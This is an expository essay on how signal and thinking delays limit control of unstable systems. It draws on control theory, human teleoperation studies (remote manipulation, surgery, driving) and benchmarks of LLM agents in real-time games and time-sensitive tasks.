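In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) model a person balancing a stick as a linear system. They prove that no rule for turning what the person sees into movement can keep the worst-case amplification of measurement noise below this factor, e^(*ad*). With a visual delay of 0.3 seconds, which they take as typical, the minimum for the one-metre pendulum is about 2.6. Their formula for a real stick uses two-thirds of its length, so this pendulum corresponds to a uniform stick 1.5 metres long.

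Disturbances limit non-linear controllers too. Suppose a gust adds a hundredth of a degree to the error in the pendulum's predicted motion. By the time a correction from the Moon can take effect, that error may have grown to 30 degrees. Thinking beforehand would help only if the mind could forecast the gust, because the pendulum falls while the signal reporting the gust is still in transit.

Delay does little harm when *ad* is small. *To react or not to react* (2014), a study of people balancing a stick on a computer screen, states that, in its model, a response delay affects only the size of the oscillations when it is short compared with the time the stick takes to fall.

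The choice of viewpoint can matter more than the delay. Leong and Doyle show that watching only a low point on the stick multiplies the minimum amplification by a second factor. For a light stick watched at half its effective length, that factor is nearly six, compared with 2.6 for a delay of 0.3 seconds. A remote mind depends on whatever cameras are installed, so it may do worse than the delay alone would suggest.

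### Why more bandwidth doesn't help

Perhaps the mind on the Moon just needs a better link. The data-rate theorem shows how little information balancing requires. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, asked how low the data rate can fall before no method of coding and control can stabilise a system. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter also derived the threshold for linear systems. For a single quantity that grows at rate *a*, the controller must receive at least

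*a* / ln 2 bits per second.

The one-metre pendulum needs about 4.5 bits per second to hold the error steady. In one second, the range of places where it might be grows about 23-fold, and narrowing the range by the same factor takes 4.5 bits. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) also shows that the controller needs one extra bit per second to halve the error every second.

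A thousand-bit message therefore contains as many bits as are needed to control the pendulum for nearly four minutes. But a controller can't receive that information in advance, because most of it would describe gusts that haven't happened yet. A higher data rate gives the mind on the Moon a more precise measurement of the pendulum's state 1.28 seconds ago, but its command still takes another 1.28 seconds to arrive.

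The sensor may be able to send less than the theorem's minimum if the timing of its messages carries information. In the scheme that Khojasteh and colleagues analyse, the sensor transmits only when the error in the controller's estimate reaches an agreed size. The controller can then infer the size of the error from a message's arrival, and a single bit can give the error's direction. An unknown delay makes the timing less informative because the controller can't tell exactly when the sensor sent the message. If the delay can be as long as the time the error takes to double, about 0.22 seconds for the one-metre pendulum, the sensor can no longer send less than the minimum, and with longer delays it has to send more.

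Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the idea on an 18 cm plywood pendulum with two small propellers. Its growth rate of 7.32 per second gives a theoretical minimum of 10.56 bits per second. When the delay was at most 6 milliseconds, one-bit messages averaging 8.66 bits per second kept the pendulum upright. When the delay could reach 15 milliseconds, each message needed 7 bits. The delay in these tests varied at random, as it does on a busy network. A radio signal's travel time from the Moon is very predictable, so the mind there could work out when each message left. That would save it some bits, but it wouldn't shorten the time the pendulum falls before a correction arrives.

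### How far ahead a better mind can see

A fast mind could use its extra thought to filter out noise and make a better estimate of the pendulum's state. The benefit is surprisingly small. If an error starts at *e*₀ and the controller can tolerate an error of *E*, predictions remain useful for

(1/*a*) ln(*E*/*e*₀).

Suppose the controller can tolerate an error of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and its estimate is accurate to 0.001 radians. Its prediction stays within that tolerance for 1.7 seconds, which is too short to balance the pendulum from the Moon. Making the estimate a thousand times more accurate adds about 2.2 seconds, for a total of 3.9 seconds. The mind on the Moon could then balance the pendulum, provided the air was perfectly still and the model was as accurate as the estimate. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 2.2 seconds. Balancing the pendulum from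 Mars, even at its closest, would require improving the estimate by a factor with about 500 digits.

The same formula gives much longer horizons for slow systems. If the errors in a forecast of large weather patterns double every two days, they grow by about 1 per cent during the longest signal round trip to Mars, so the delay would cause almost none of the forecast's error. At that rate, a thousandfold better starting estimate would extend the forecast by 20 days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster and spread to the larger patterns.

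The table compares the pendulum with two slower systems: a process whose errors double every hour and the assumed weather forecast. The last three columns give the factor by which an error grows during the round trip.

| System | Delay at which simple feedback fails | 10,000 km of fibre | Moon | Mars at its farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-metre pendulum | 0.32 seconds | 1.4 | 3,000 | A number with over 3,600 digits |
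| Errors double every hour | 87 minutes | 1.00002 | 1.0005 | 1.7 |
| Errors double every two days | 2.9 days | 1.0000004 | 1.00001 | 1.01 |

The feedback limit for weather is only theoretical, because nobody can control the weather. A controller on Mars could hold the hourly process with simple feedback, even when the planet is farthest away. Both this process and the pendulum are tracking tasks. Whether distance rules out remote control depends on *ad*, the ratio of the delay to the time the system takes to run away.

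### How long to think

So far we have assumed that the remote mind thinks instantly, and we have not considered a rival on the spot. The rival's delay comes from thinking instead of distance, and the situation changes while it thinks. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several AI researchers treated thinking time as a resource that a program should budget. Dean and Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm", and Eric Horvitz studied how long such programs should run. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each further step of computation as an action, whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss caused by the delay.

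Thinking that can't change the decision has no value by Russell and Wefald's measure. A shopper choosing between two equally long queues gains little by studying them, while a patient choosing between two operations may gain a great deal from another day's thought. The harm from delay also varies, since the queues grow while the shopper thinks, but the patient may lose nothing by waiting until tomorrow.

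A simple model puts the two effects together. Let the quality of a decision after thinking for time *t* be 1 − e^(−*t*/*q*), where a small *q* means that good answers come quickly. Let the value of any answer fade as e^(−*t*/*w*), where a small *w* means that the opportunity soon passes. The value of deciding at time *t* is then

*V*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*t*/*q*)) e^(−*t*/*w*).

It is worth thinking for longer as long as quality rises proportionally faster than the opportunity fades. The two rates are equal at

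*t* = *q* ln(1 + *w*/*q*),

which is the best time to stop. A local mind that stops then still loses some value to haste and some to lateness. An infinitely fast remote mind gives a perfect answer, but the answer loses value in transit and is worth e^(−*D*/*w*) on arrival, where *D* is the round-trip transit time.

The two cases below use invented numbers to illustrate the model. One is a judgement that takes several seconds to get right, and the other is close to a reflex.

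| Case | *q* | *w* | Local mind thinks for | Value of its decision | Value from an instant mind on the Moon | Longest round trip at which the instant mind wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered judgement | 5 s | 10 s | 5.5 s | 0.38 | 0.77 | 9.5 s |
| Near-reflex | 0.2 s | 1 s | 0.36 s | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.54 s |

The mind on the Moon is worth twice as much as the local one for the considered judgement, and about a seventh as much for the near-reflex. The last column comes from setting the two values equal, which gives *D* = *w* ln(1 + *q*/*w*) + *q* ln(1 + *w*/*q*). In both cases *D* is longer than the local mind's thinking time, so the remote mind can answer later and still do better, because the local mind stopped thinking before its answer was very good. The break-even rule required the remote mind to answer first because it assumed equally good decisions.

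The remote mind can gain most of this advantage with a finite speedup. If it thinks ten times faster than the local mind, *q* falls from 5 seconds to 0.5 and its considered judgement is worth 0.63 after transit. At a hundred times the local mind's speed, the value is 0.75, close to the ceiling of 0.77. In this model, distance doesn't change how long the remote mind should think, because transit reduces the value of every answer by the same proportion.

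With a firm deadline, distance does change the best thinking time. If the considered judgement were worthless after 4 seconds, a mind on the Moon would have only 1.44 seconds to think. With a 2-second deadline, even an instant answer from the Moon would arrive too late. The smooth curves also assume that the mind knows *q* and *w*, but in an unfamiliar emergency it may know neither, and estimating them takes time.

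This creates a regress, because a mind could spend all its time deciding how long to think. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, describe a practical way to avoid this. Their Procedural Reasoning System chooses among ready-made plans, by default using quick rules with a fixed maximum running time. For example, once it picks a way to reach a goal, it doesn't reconsider unless that way fails, even if a better option appears. Separate plans let it deliberate at length about which plan to follow, but a new event interrupts them as it would any other plan. Designers can make the system cautious by triggering these deliberation plans often, or bold by triggering them rarely.

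Quick interruption ensures that such a system notices a change in time, but Ingrand and Georgeff warn that its designers must still ensure that it responds in time. A remote mind can't notice a change until at least the one-way signal time has passed. Any rule for when it should stop thinking and act must therefore use a forecast of the situation, which, like any other forecast, gets worse as *ad* grows.

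### What can be done about delay

Engineers have used prediction to compensate for delay since at least the 1950s. *Random walk and balancing* describes the Smith predictor, a method from 1957, as the classical solution, and mentions a proposal that the human cerebellum contains predictors of this kind. The Smith predictor runs a model of the process without the delay and corrects it when the real measurements arrive. In its original form it can't stabilise an unstable system, so such systems need other designs, such as the one Kunisch and Rodrigues use. Prediction works well when disturbances are rare or predictable, *ad* is small and the model is good. Otherwise, the controller acts on predictions that turn out to be wrong.

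A local delegate reduces the delay itself. A small computer beside the pendulum, with a loop delay of 10 milliseconds, has an *ad* of about 0.03, so it can keep the pendulum upright with very simple feedback. The mind on the Moon can then decide where the balanced pendulum should go. The system it controls no longer runs away and, like the shower, can be managed at any delay with gentle enough corrections.

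The delegate has to handle whatever happens before new instructions can arrive, including situations nobody prepared it for. Better reasoning would help, but as the delegate makes more of the decisions, it becomes the local mind and the remote mind's speed matters less. If the delegate fails, the remote mind has to balance the pendulum itself, with the original *ad* of about 8.

It may also be possible to make the system slower or stable, although some systems, such as an incoming missile, are outside the operator's control. Raising the pendulum's weight to four times the height halves *a*. If the pendulum hangs down instead, as Leong and Doyle note, small disturbances no longer grow, so a mind at any distance could leave it alone. Leong and Doyle describe a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. In their example, a longer stick is more robust but less efficient. Similarly, a vehicle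 that drives at walking pace gives its distant driver more time before each hazard but delivers less in a day.

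## Experiments with people working at a distance

Control theory predicts when a late correction will fail, but people don't correct errors by a fixed formula. Someone who realises that the picture is late may slow down, guess ahead or stop and wait. Since the early 1960s, researchers have studied these responses by giving the same people the same task with different artificial delays, which separates the effect of delay from differences in skill. All the participants thought at ordinary human speed, so the experiments measure how much delay harms performance but not how much of that loss a faster thinker could recover. Few of the tasks lasted more than several minutes.

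### Moving and waiting

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) reported an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people grasped a small block with a simple remote-controlled hand. The picture arrived up to 3.2 seconds late. People took longer as the delay grew, and the researchers could predict how much longer from measurements made without delay.

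The prediction worked because of how people coped. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he called "move and wait". The operator makes a movement without seeing its result, holds still until the picture catches up, and then makes the next one. Each wait costs one round-trip delay *D* plus a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds. If the task takes *t*₀ without delay and needs *N* waits, then roughly

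completion time = *t*₀ + *N*(*D* + 0.2 seconds).

A grasp that normally takes 4 seconds and needs five waits would take about 20 seconds with a delay of 3 seconds. The formula is almost the same as for a task in rounds. Guiding a hand to a block is normally a tracking task, because the eye corrects the hand all the way. But the block doesn't move, so the operator can break the movement into steps and wait for the result of each.

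Ferrell also found that the number of waits rises with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted error. Reducing the permitted error from 1 centimetre to 1 millimetre therefore adds as many waits as reducing it from 10 centimetres to 1 centimetre.

Ferrell's mechanical hand could only move in two directions and grip. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the test at MIT with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running videotape from one recorder to another. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials altogether. All three made a move and then waited to see the result before moving again, although nobody had suggested it. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay.

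By Ferrell's formula, a tenfold increase means that the students spent about 85 per cent of the total time waiting for the picture. An infinitely fast thinker and arm making the same moves could have saved only the other 15 per cent. Better planning might have reduced the number of moves, but some of the students' mistakes came from the flat television picture. They often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. Without delay, they had judged depth by moving the peg back and forth until it looked right. This took many quick looks and was impossible with a 3.5-second delay.

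Delay also made some differences in difficulty matter more. The size of the hole in the plate made little difference to how long students took to fit it without delay, but with the delay they took significantly longer when the hole was smaller. Black's figures leave out the worst mistakes, because he stopped any trial in which a student disarranged the objects and ran it again later, which might not be possible when repairing a satellite.

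### When the object won't wait

Moving and waiting works only if nothing important changes during the wait. Black's students had trouble even with stationary blocks, because their hands drifted while they tried to hold the controls still, and breathing was enough to spoil a precise alignment.

Delay causes more serious trouble when the target is moving. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) asked two engineering students at Stanford to steer a line on a screen with a knob, as if keeping a vehicle on a winding road. He varied the speed of the road and the lag, which ranged from a quarter of a second to 6 seconds. In one version, the students saw where the road was at the moment their steering took effect, but saw their own vehicle late. They turned at the right times, apart from an ordinary reaction time, but often by too much or too little.

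In a harder version, one student had to keep the delayed line on the road without seeing the road ahead. With a lag of 3 seconds and the road at half speed, he lost control completely, and his line swung left as the road swung right. The quickest bends repeated every 7.5 seconds, so the lag and his reaction time together made his corrections almost half a cycle late.

With a 6-second lag and the road at quarter speed, the delay was the same fraction of each bend, but he had twice as long to think. He now waited to see where the road might go and moved in steps that matched the road only at its furthest points to either side. The extra time may have helped him choose a different strategy, but he still missed most of the road between those points.

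Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested what happens when people can't wait. Participants guided the tip of a robot arm along a set path with up to 2.5 seconds of added delay. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause, which took longer but kept them close to the path. The researchers then set the pace and allowed 90 seconds for the whole path. Errors now kept growing as the delay rose beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people couldn't finish.

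Korte and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1.5 to 2 seconds. This is approximate, because the video link added as much as another half-second of delay and the differences in the paced trials were not statistically significant across all participants. The threshold probably also depends on the task, since it marks the point where people changed strategy on one path.

Practice makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Korte and colleagues found that experienced operators did much better than novices. Errors were also lower when the delays came in increasing rather than random order, presumably because people had time to adapt. A study that always increases the delay may therefore underestimate its harm. Adams used increasing delays, but he let the students practise at each setting until their scores levelled off. One student still improved after another hour and a half at a single setting.

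### Remote surgery

Surgeons need far more precision than Black's students, and delays too short to notice can affect them. For *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) built a simulator in which students with no surgical experience stitched a virtual colon with delays of 0 to 300 milliseconds, in steps of 50. The students took longer as the delay increased across the whole range, but their stitching errors rose significantly only between 0 and 100 milliseconds. At 200 and 300 milliseconds, many moved and waited, which seems to have kept the errors from growing further.

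Ichihara and Miura conclude that people lose precision without realising it when the delay is 150 milliseconds or less. They base this partly on blood flow in a brain region that coordinates hand and eye, and they had usable data from only seven students. But Adams had noticed something similar. One of his students did little better with a quarter-second lag than with a half-second one, and sometimes did worse. The student felt the shorter lag as sluggish steering and overcorrected.

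In remote surgery, longer delays can injure the patient. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (2026) describes a stitching test with delays of 5, 300, 600 and 900 milliseconds. Without assistance, tissue tore in 2 of 15 stitches at 600 milliseconds and in 7 of 15 at 900. Stitch quality had already begun to fall at 300 milliseconds, before tearing appeared.

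Operations on patients have mostly involved shorter delays. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery*, a literature review, gives a total delay of 155 milliseconds for the first transatlantic robot-assisted gallbladder removal and 135 to 140 milliseconds for a series of operations between two hospitals in Ontario. Since these delays are so close, equipment rather than distance must have caused most of the delay in Ontario.

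Networks have improved since then. In a randomised trial in China, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (2026), the average network round trip ranged from 20.1 milliseconds over 1,000 km to 47.5 milliseconds over 2,800 km. A round trip through an ideal straight fibre would take 28 milliseconds over the longer route, so a better network could save less than 20 milliseconds. Processing the video can take much longer. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* describes a test over 300 km in which commands took 18 milliseconds and video took 350. Successful surgery across 2,800 km is therefore good evidence that distances on Earth are manageable, but weak evidence that a surgeon on Earth could operate on someone near the Moon.

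### Remote driving

A remote driver in traffic often can't pause the way a remote surgeon usually can. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a test in which a car took up to 750 milliseconds to follow the distant driver's steering. Most of this delay came from the car's steering system rather than the network. The researchers considered the car safe below 20 km/h. At that speed, it travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds, compared with 21 metres at 100 km/h. Their limit is a judgement based on about 250 seconds of recorded driving, and they didn't compare drivers at different delays.

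How much a delay varies matters as well as how long it is. Earlier studies cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that remote drivers cope better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. A driver can learn to turn the wheel half a second early if the delay is constant, but not if it keeps changing.

### Conversation

Talking also depends on timing. In *One-way transmission time* (2003), the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, recommends that network planners keep one-way delay at or below 400 milliseconds. It warns that much shorter delays can affect highly interactive uses, including many phone calls and video conferences.

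In ordinary conversation, people typically leave about a fifth of a second between turns. With a one-way delay of 400 milliseconds, someone who asks a question hears about a second of silence before the answer. They may take this for hesitation and start speaking again while the reply is on its way. On a call to the Moon, the silence would last about 2.8 seconds, and a mind that could think of its answer instantly would shorten it by only a fifth of a second.

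If a negotiation on Earth involves 200 questions and answers and takes an hour, holding it between Earth and the Moon would add less than nine minutes of signal delay. The delay would disrupt interruptions more, because an objection would reach the speaker more than two and a half seconds after the words that provoked it. Negotiators might also mistake the silence after an offer for reluctance. Both sides could allow for this once they knew the delay, or exchange written proposals instead. With Mars at its nearest, the same 200 exchanges would take almost 21 extra hours, so the negotiators would have to put much more into each message.

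### What restores performance

Predictive displays and local automation can both reduce the number of waits. A predictive display shows the operator where the arm or vehicle should be now, before the real picture arrives. Adams's students had to calculate this in their heads from their recent knob movements.

The stitching test in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* included a modern version of this idea, which uses a simulated copy of the operation to predict its state. With this aid, no tissue tore at a delay of 600 milliseconds. At 900 milliseconds, tissue tore in 3 of 15 stitches with the aid and 7 of 15 without it. If the aid had no effect on tearing and the stitches were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The overall quality scores are somewhat stronger evidence that the aid helped.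 Even with the aid, a one-in-five chance of tearing would be unacceptable in a patient.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a different solution for work on the Moon and beyond. A computer at the scene would make limited decisions while a person on Earth supervised it. This arrangement, called supervisory control, is an early form of the local delegate. In the earlier example of a 20-second grasp, it could reduce the number of waits from five to one and the total time to about 7 seconds.

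Early tests favored supervisory control. McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1966) found that it had some advantages when a task was hard to control directly. Operators in the simulation also managed well with only intermittent pictures, which suggests that they didn't need much bandwidth. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tried three increasingly automatic levels of control and found an advantage both without delay and with a 3-second delay. Because the advantage appeared even without delay, some of the benefit came from automation itself and would also be available to a local operator.

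In shared autonomy, the person and the local machine control the movement together. Black's students sometimes pressed the arm's jaws so hard against the table that the arm couldn't move sideways, and they took several rounds to notice. A local controller that limited the pressure could have prevented this while leaving the rest of the movement to the students. The time shared autonomy saves depends on how many of the waits come from problems the machine can detect.

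Remote surgery has relied on a much more capable delegate, a surgeon beside the patient. In the Chinese trial *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, this surgeon could take control of the robot immediately if anything failed. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports five operations with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. During the first, a local cable was disconnected and the bedside surgeon had to take over.

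## Experiments with AI agents while the clock runs

People who steer a robot arm over a slow link think quickly enough, but they see the results of their actions late. AI agents built on large language models, which reason by producing text, may run close to the scene but often need many seconds to choose an action, and the scene changes while they think. Most tests hide this delay because the task waits for the agent's answer. Since 2025, several research groups have tested agents on tasks that continue while the agent thinks. A slow agent nearby and a fast mind far away both act on old information, so these tests provide some evidence of how acting late affects performance.

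### Paused and live games

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) built RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of video game. The agent runs through levels in Mario, steers a snake to food in Snake, places falling pieces in Tetris, dodges obstacles in Temple, steers and shoots along a river in River, or flaps a bird through gaps between pipes in Bird. It receives a text description of the game and a choice of legal actions. While the agent decides, the game continues under its previous command, so Mario keeps running towards whatever is in front of him. The score is the agent's furthest progress as a percentage of a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

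The researchers ran the same test games with the clock paused during each decision and with it live. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response in the live games, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, meaning it scores ready-made choices instead of writing an answer.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
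|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev at every game except River when the clock was paused. With the clock live, Jev did better at all six, averaging 13.51 to GPT-6.1-sol's 1.51. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's median response took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved about 21 times. The model's live Snake score is equivalent to eating one piece of food in ten games.

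GPT-6.1-sol's average live score was already so close to zero that it hardly changed when Pan and colleagues made the games run twice as fast. The live result therefore shows that 19 seconds is far too long for these games, but not how much faster the model would have to be. Jev's scores are more informative. A delay of about half a second cut its average by about half, from 28.3 in paused games to 13.5 in live ones. The average fell further to 10.9 at one and a half times the live speed and 6.6 at double speed.

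Bird was the only game in which Jev did no worse live than paused. In that game, the agent chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which the bird keeps following while the agent thinks about the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest this may explain why delay did less harm, although they didn't test the explanation separately.

The games were also easier to interpret than most real scenes, because the text gave the agents exact positions and sometimes an estimate of the time until a collision. An agent that had to work these out from video would make mistakes and take longer, so the live scores may overstate how well all the models would do with real scenes.

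### Quick answers that are wrong

The fastest model did not score highest, as GPT-6.1-sol's failure might suggest it would. All ten decision models in the comparison responded in less than a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The fastest, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42. Open-Jev-2B took 0.41 seconds and scored about as badly as GPT-6.1-sol. The two best, StartLux 27B and Clef 27B, took 0.82 and 0.65 seconds, longer than Jev.

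These models come from different makers, so they differ in much more than speed. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison within one family, Qwen2.5, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger models usually give better answers but take longer. The researchers also sped up each model by storing some of its numbers less precisely, which makes its answers worse if taken too far.

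One of the two tests, HFTBench, replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from one day in August 2024. When the gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough, the agents decide whether to trade, and those that respond sooner get better prices. In the other test, models fight each other in the video game *Street Fighter*.

The best balance of speed and quality differed between tests. In the trading simulation, the largest model won with a response latency of 713 milliseconds and a gain of 26.5 per cent on the day. A model half its size answered in 386 milliseconds but lost 7 per cent because its decisions were bad. In *Street Fighter*, a model with 3 billion parameters and a latency of 195 milliseconds had the highest rating. A larger model that took 354 milliseconds and a smaller one that took 142 both did worse. The game accepts only about five actions per second,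 so reducing latency below 200 milliseconds brings no benefit.

Comparing two versions of the largest trading model comes close to isolating the effect of delay, because storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 typically has almost no effect on the quality of its answers. Switching to 8 bits cut the latency from 1,302 to 801 milliseconds and raised the daily gain from 17.2 to 23.1 per cent. The slower version's extra half-second therefore reduced profit by about a quarter. Compressing the model much further cut the latency to 558 milliseconds but ruined its output and left no profit.

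The simulated price gets worse steadily as an agent takes longer, which is a gentler penalty than most contested tasks impose. One day's prices for two shares are also a weak basis for estimating profits. The *Street Fighter* results likewise give only a rough ranking of the best settings. Kang and colleagues played 40 matches between each pair of models, and the best compression setting won 80 per cent of them, one match more than another setting that won 77.5 per cent.

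### Time pressure and difficulty

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) varied the time available and the difficulty of the task separately. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym consists of three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake to food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner who acts independently. The gym measures time in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model produces, so the results don't depend on the computer that runs the model. After a fixed number of tokens, the game moves on whether or not the agent has chosen an action.

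The researchers compared two kinds of agent built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The planning agent reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves. The reactive agent answers within every step. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result in any of the runs.

When Wen and colleagues cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. It was often still reasoning about a position that no longer existed. The reactive agent kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. In Snake, for example, it went straight for the nearest food and trapped itself.

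Simply interrupting the slow model didn't combine the strengths of both models. When the researchers forced it to answer within the time limit, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the quick model. Its unfinished reasoning usually produced no useful action. Similarly, the contract algorithms of the 1990s may return nothing if stopped early.

Office work can have deadlines too. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. In one of the time-sensitive tasks, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An action outside the permitted period counts as a failure.

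OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse on the time-sensitive tasks the more it reasoned, although extra reasoning greatly helped it on tasks that mainly required a long series of correct actions.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Tasks requiring many actions | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers then repeated the time-sensitive tasks without counting the time the models spent generating their answers. GPT-5's success rate at high effort rose from 0 to 34.4 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Both models had therefore failed some tasks only because they were too slow. GPT-5 still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks. Some of these required several actions within a narrow period, but the software that ran the agents allowed only one at a time, so part of the difficulty came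 from the test set-up.

The models tested in Gaia2 are old by now, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The drop in performance when the clock runs has persisted, though. GPT-6.1-sol, a much newer model, still lost almost its whole score when the games no longer paused for its moves.

A faster agent can also do better because it has time for more decisions. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, tested agents that rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and high winds. They converted each second of thinking into 30 frames of the simulation, during which the hazard developed and the agent stood still. In the fires, GPT-5 saved 73 per cent of the objects' value when the simulation paused for it to think, and 35 per cent when the simulation kept running. A simple rule-based agent saved 33 per cent with the pause and 35 per cent without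 it. Averaged over all three hazards, the much older GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-5 without the pause, at 25 per cent against 21. GPT-3.5 took 2.5 seconds per decision to GPT-5's 4, so it had time for 11 actions rather than 9.

### Thinking time and transit time

Better hardware could remove most of the delay in these experiments. On the token clock, a computer eight times faster could produce 32,000 tokens in the time 4,000 take now, which would raise the score of Wen and colleagues' planning agent from 0.05 to 0.92. If GPT-6.1-sol ran a hundred times faster, its average response in RealtimeBench would take about 0.2 seconds, assuming computation accounts for nearly all of the delay. Its live scores could then come much closer to its paused ones.

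If an infinitely fast mind played RealtimeBench's Snake from the Moon, each command would still take effect about four moves after the observation that prompted it.

Being as far away as the Moon would probably lower an agent's score much less than thinking for 2.6 seconds per command, so the slow agents' scores are poor forecasts for distant ones. An agent that thinks for 2.6 seconds gives one command every 2.6 seconds. An agent on the Moon that thinks instantly receives a continuous stream of observations and can send a command for every move, although each command arrives late. It also knows which commands are already on their way, so it can calculate where the snake will be when the next one arrives. The board changes unpredictably only when new food appears, and the agent would lose about four moves in responding to each piece.

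Prediction would help less in the cooking game, because the partner chooses what to do next. The same delay can therefore hurt performance much more in one game than in another that runs at the same speed. A direct test of delay would give a fast model full thinking time but deliver every command a fixed number of moves late. These benchmarks vary how long the agent thinks or how fast the world moves, but none includes that test.

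The speed of the world also varies widely between tests. When Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with an ordinary clock, the games advanced once every six minutes. The snake in RealtimeBench moves 540 times as often. A mind on the Moon that thought instantly could make every move in the six-minute games on time. From Mars at its nearest, where the round trip takes 6.2 minutes, its moves would arrive just over one step late. The planning agent did poorly in those games because it thinks slowly even by human standards, a weakness the remote mind wouldn't share.

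In Gaia2, the number of steps matters more than any single delay, because the agents use one app function at a time and wait for the result before choosing the next. If a task takes 20 steps, a mind on the Moon that thinks instantly would wait a total of 52 seconds for signals to travel, which might still leave time to order the cab. On Mars at its nearest, it would wait about two hours.

### Fast and slow models side by side

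Wen and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of their two agents by running them together in a system called AgileThinker. A slow model starts planning from a snapshot of the game and keeps reasoning across several steps. Near the end of each step, a fast model reads the latest position and whatever the slow model has written so far, then chooses an action without waiting for the complete plan.

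AgileThinker did slightly worse than the planning agent when there was plenty of time, and slightly worse than the reactive agent when the games were easy. Under more demanding conditions, it scored far higher than both. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time available shrank, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder. In the six-minute version, it scored 0.88 at crossing the road, compared with 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner. Its lead was much smaller in Snake, where it scored 0.45 and the reactive agent scored 0.37.

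The fast model needs enough time to read the plan and respond to it. It did badly when given only 500 of a step's 8,000 tokens. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens for crossing the road and 2,000 for the other two games, so the designer has to tune this allowance for each task. AgileThinker also runs two models at once for part of every step, which takes more computing power than running one.

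Zheng and colleagues used a similar arrangement for their rescue tasks. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists several objects to rescue, in order, so that the agent doesn't have to stop and think before each one.
2. The agent carries out the list immediately.
3. While it moves, a second language model checks whether the current target still makes sense and suggests another if it doesn't.
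4. The software measures how much the scene has changed since the model made the list, and asks for a new list when the change passes a set limit.

This agent saved 44 per cent of the value on average, compared with 25 per cent for the best ordinary language-model agent. Most of the gain came from planning several targets at once, since the list without background checking saved 40 per cent. Background checking added only 4 percentage points to a good list, but it helped a poor plan much more, raising the simple rule-based agent from 19 per cent to 37 per cent.

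The fourth step replaces a fixed staleness time with a measurement. A plan can last for minutes in a room that isn't burning but may need replacing in seconds in the room next to the fire. The researchers tested the system on only 25 scenes per hazard, and a physical robot would have other delays. Still, the improvement is large enough that it probably isn't an accident of the test scenes.

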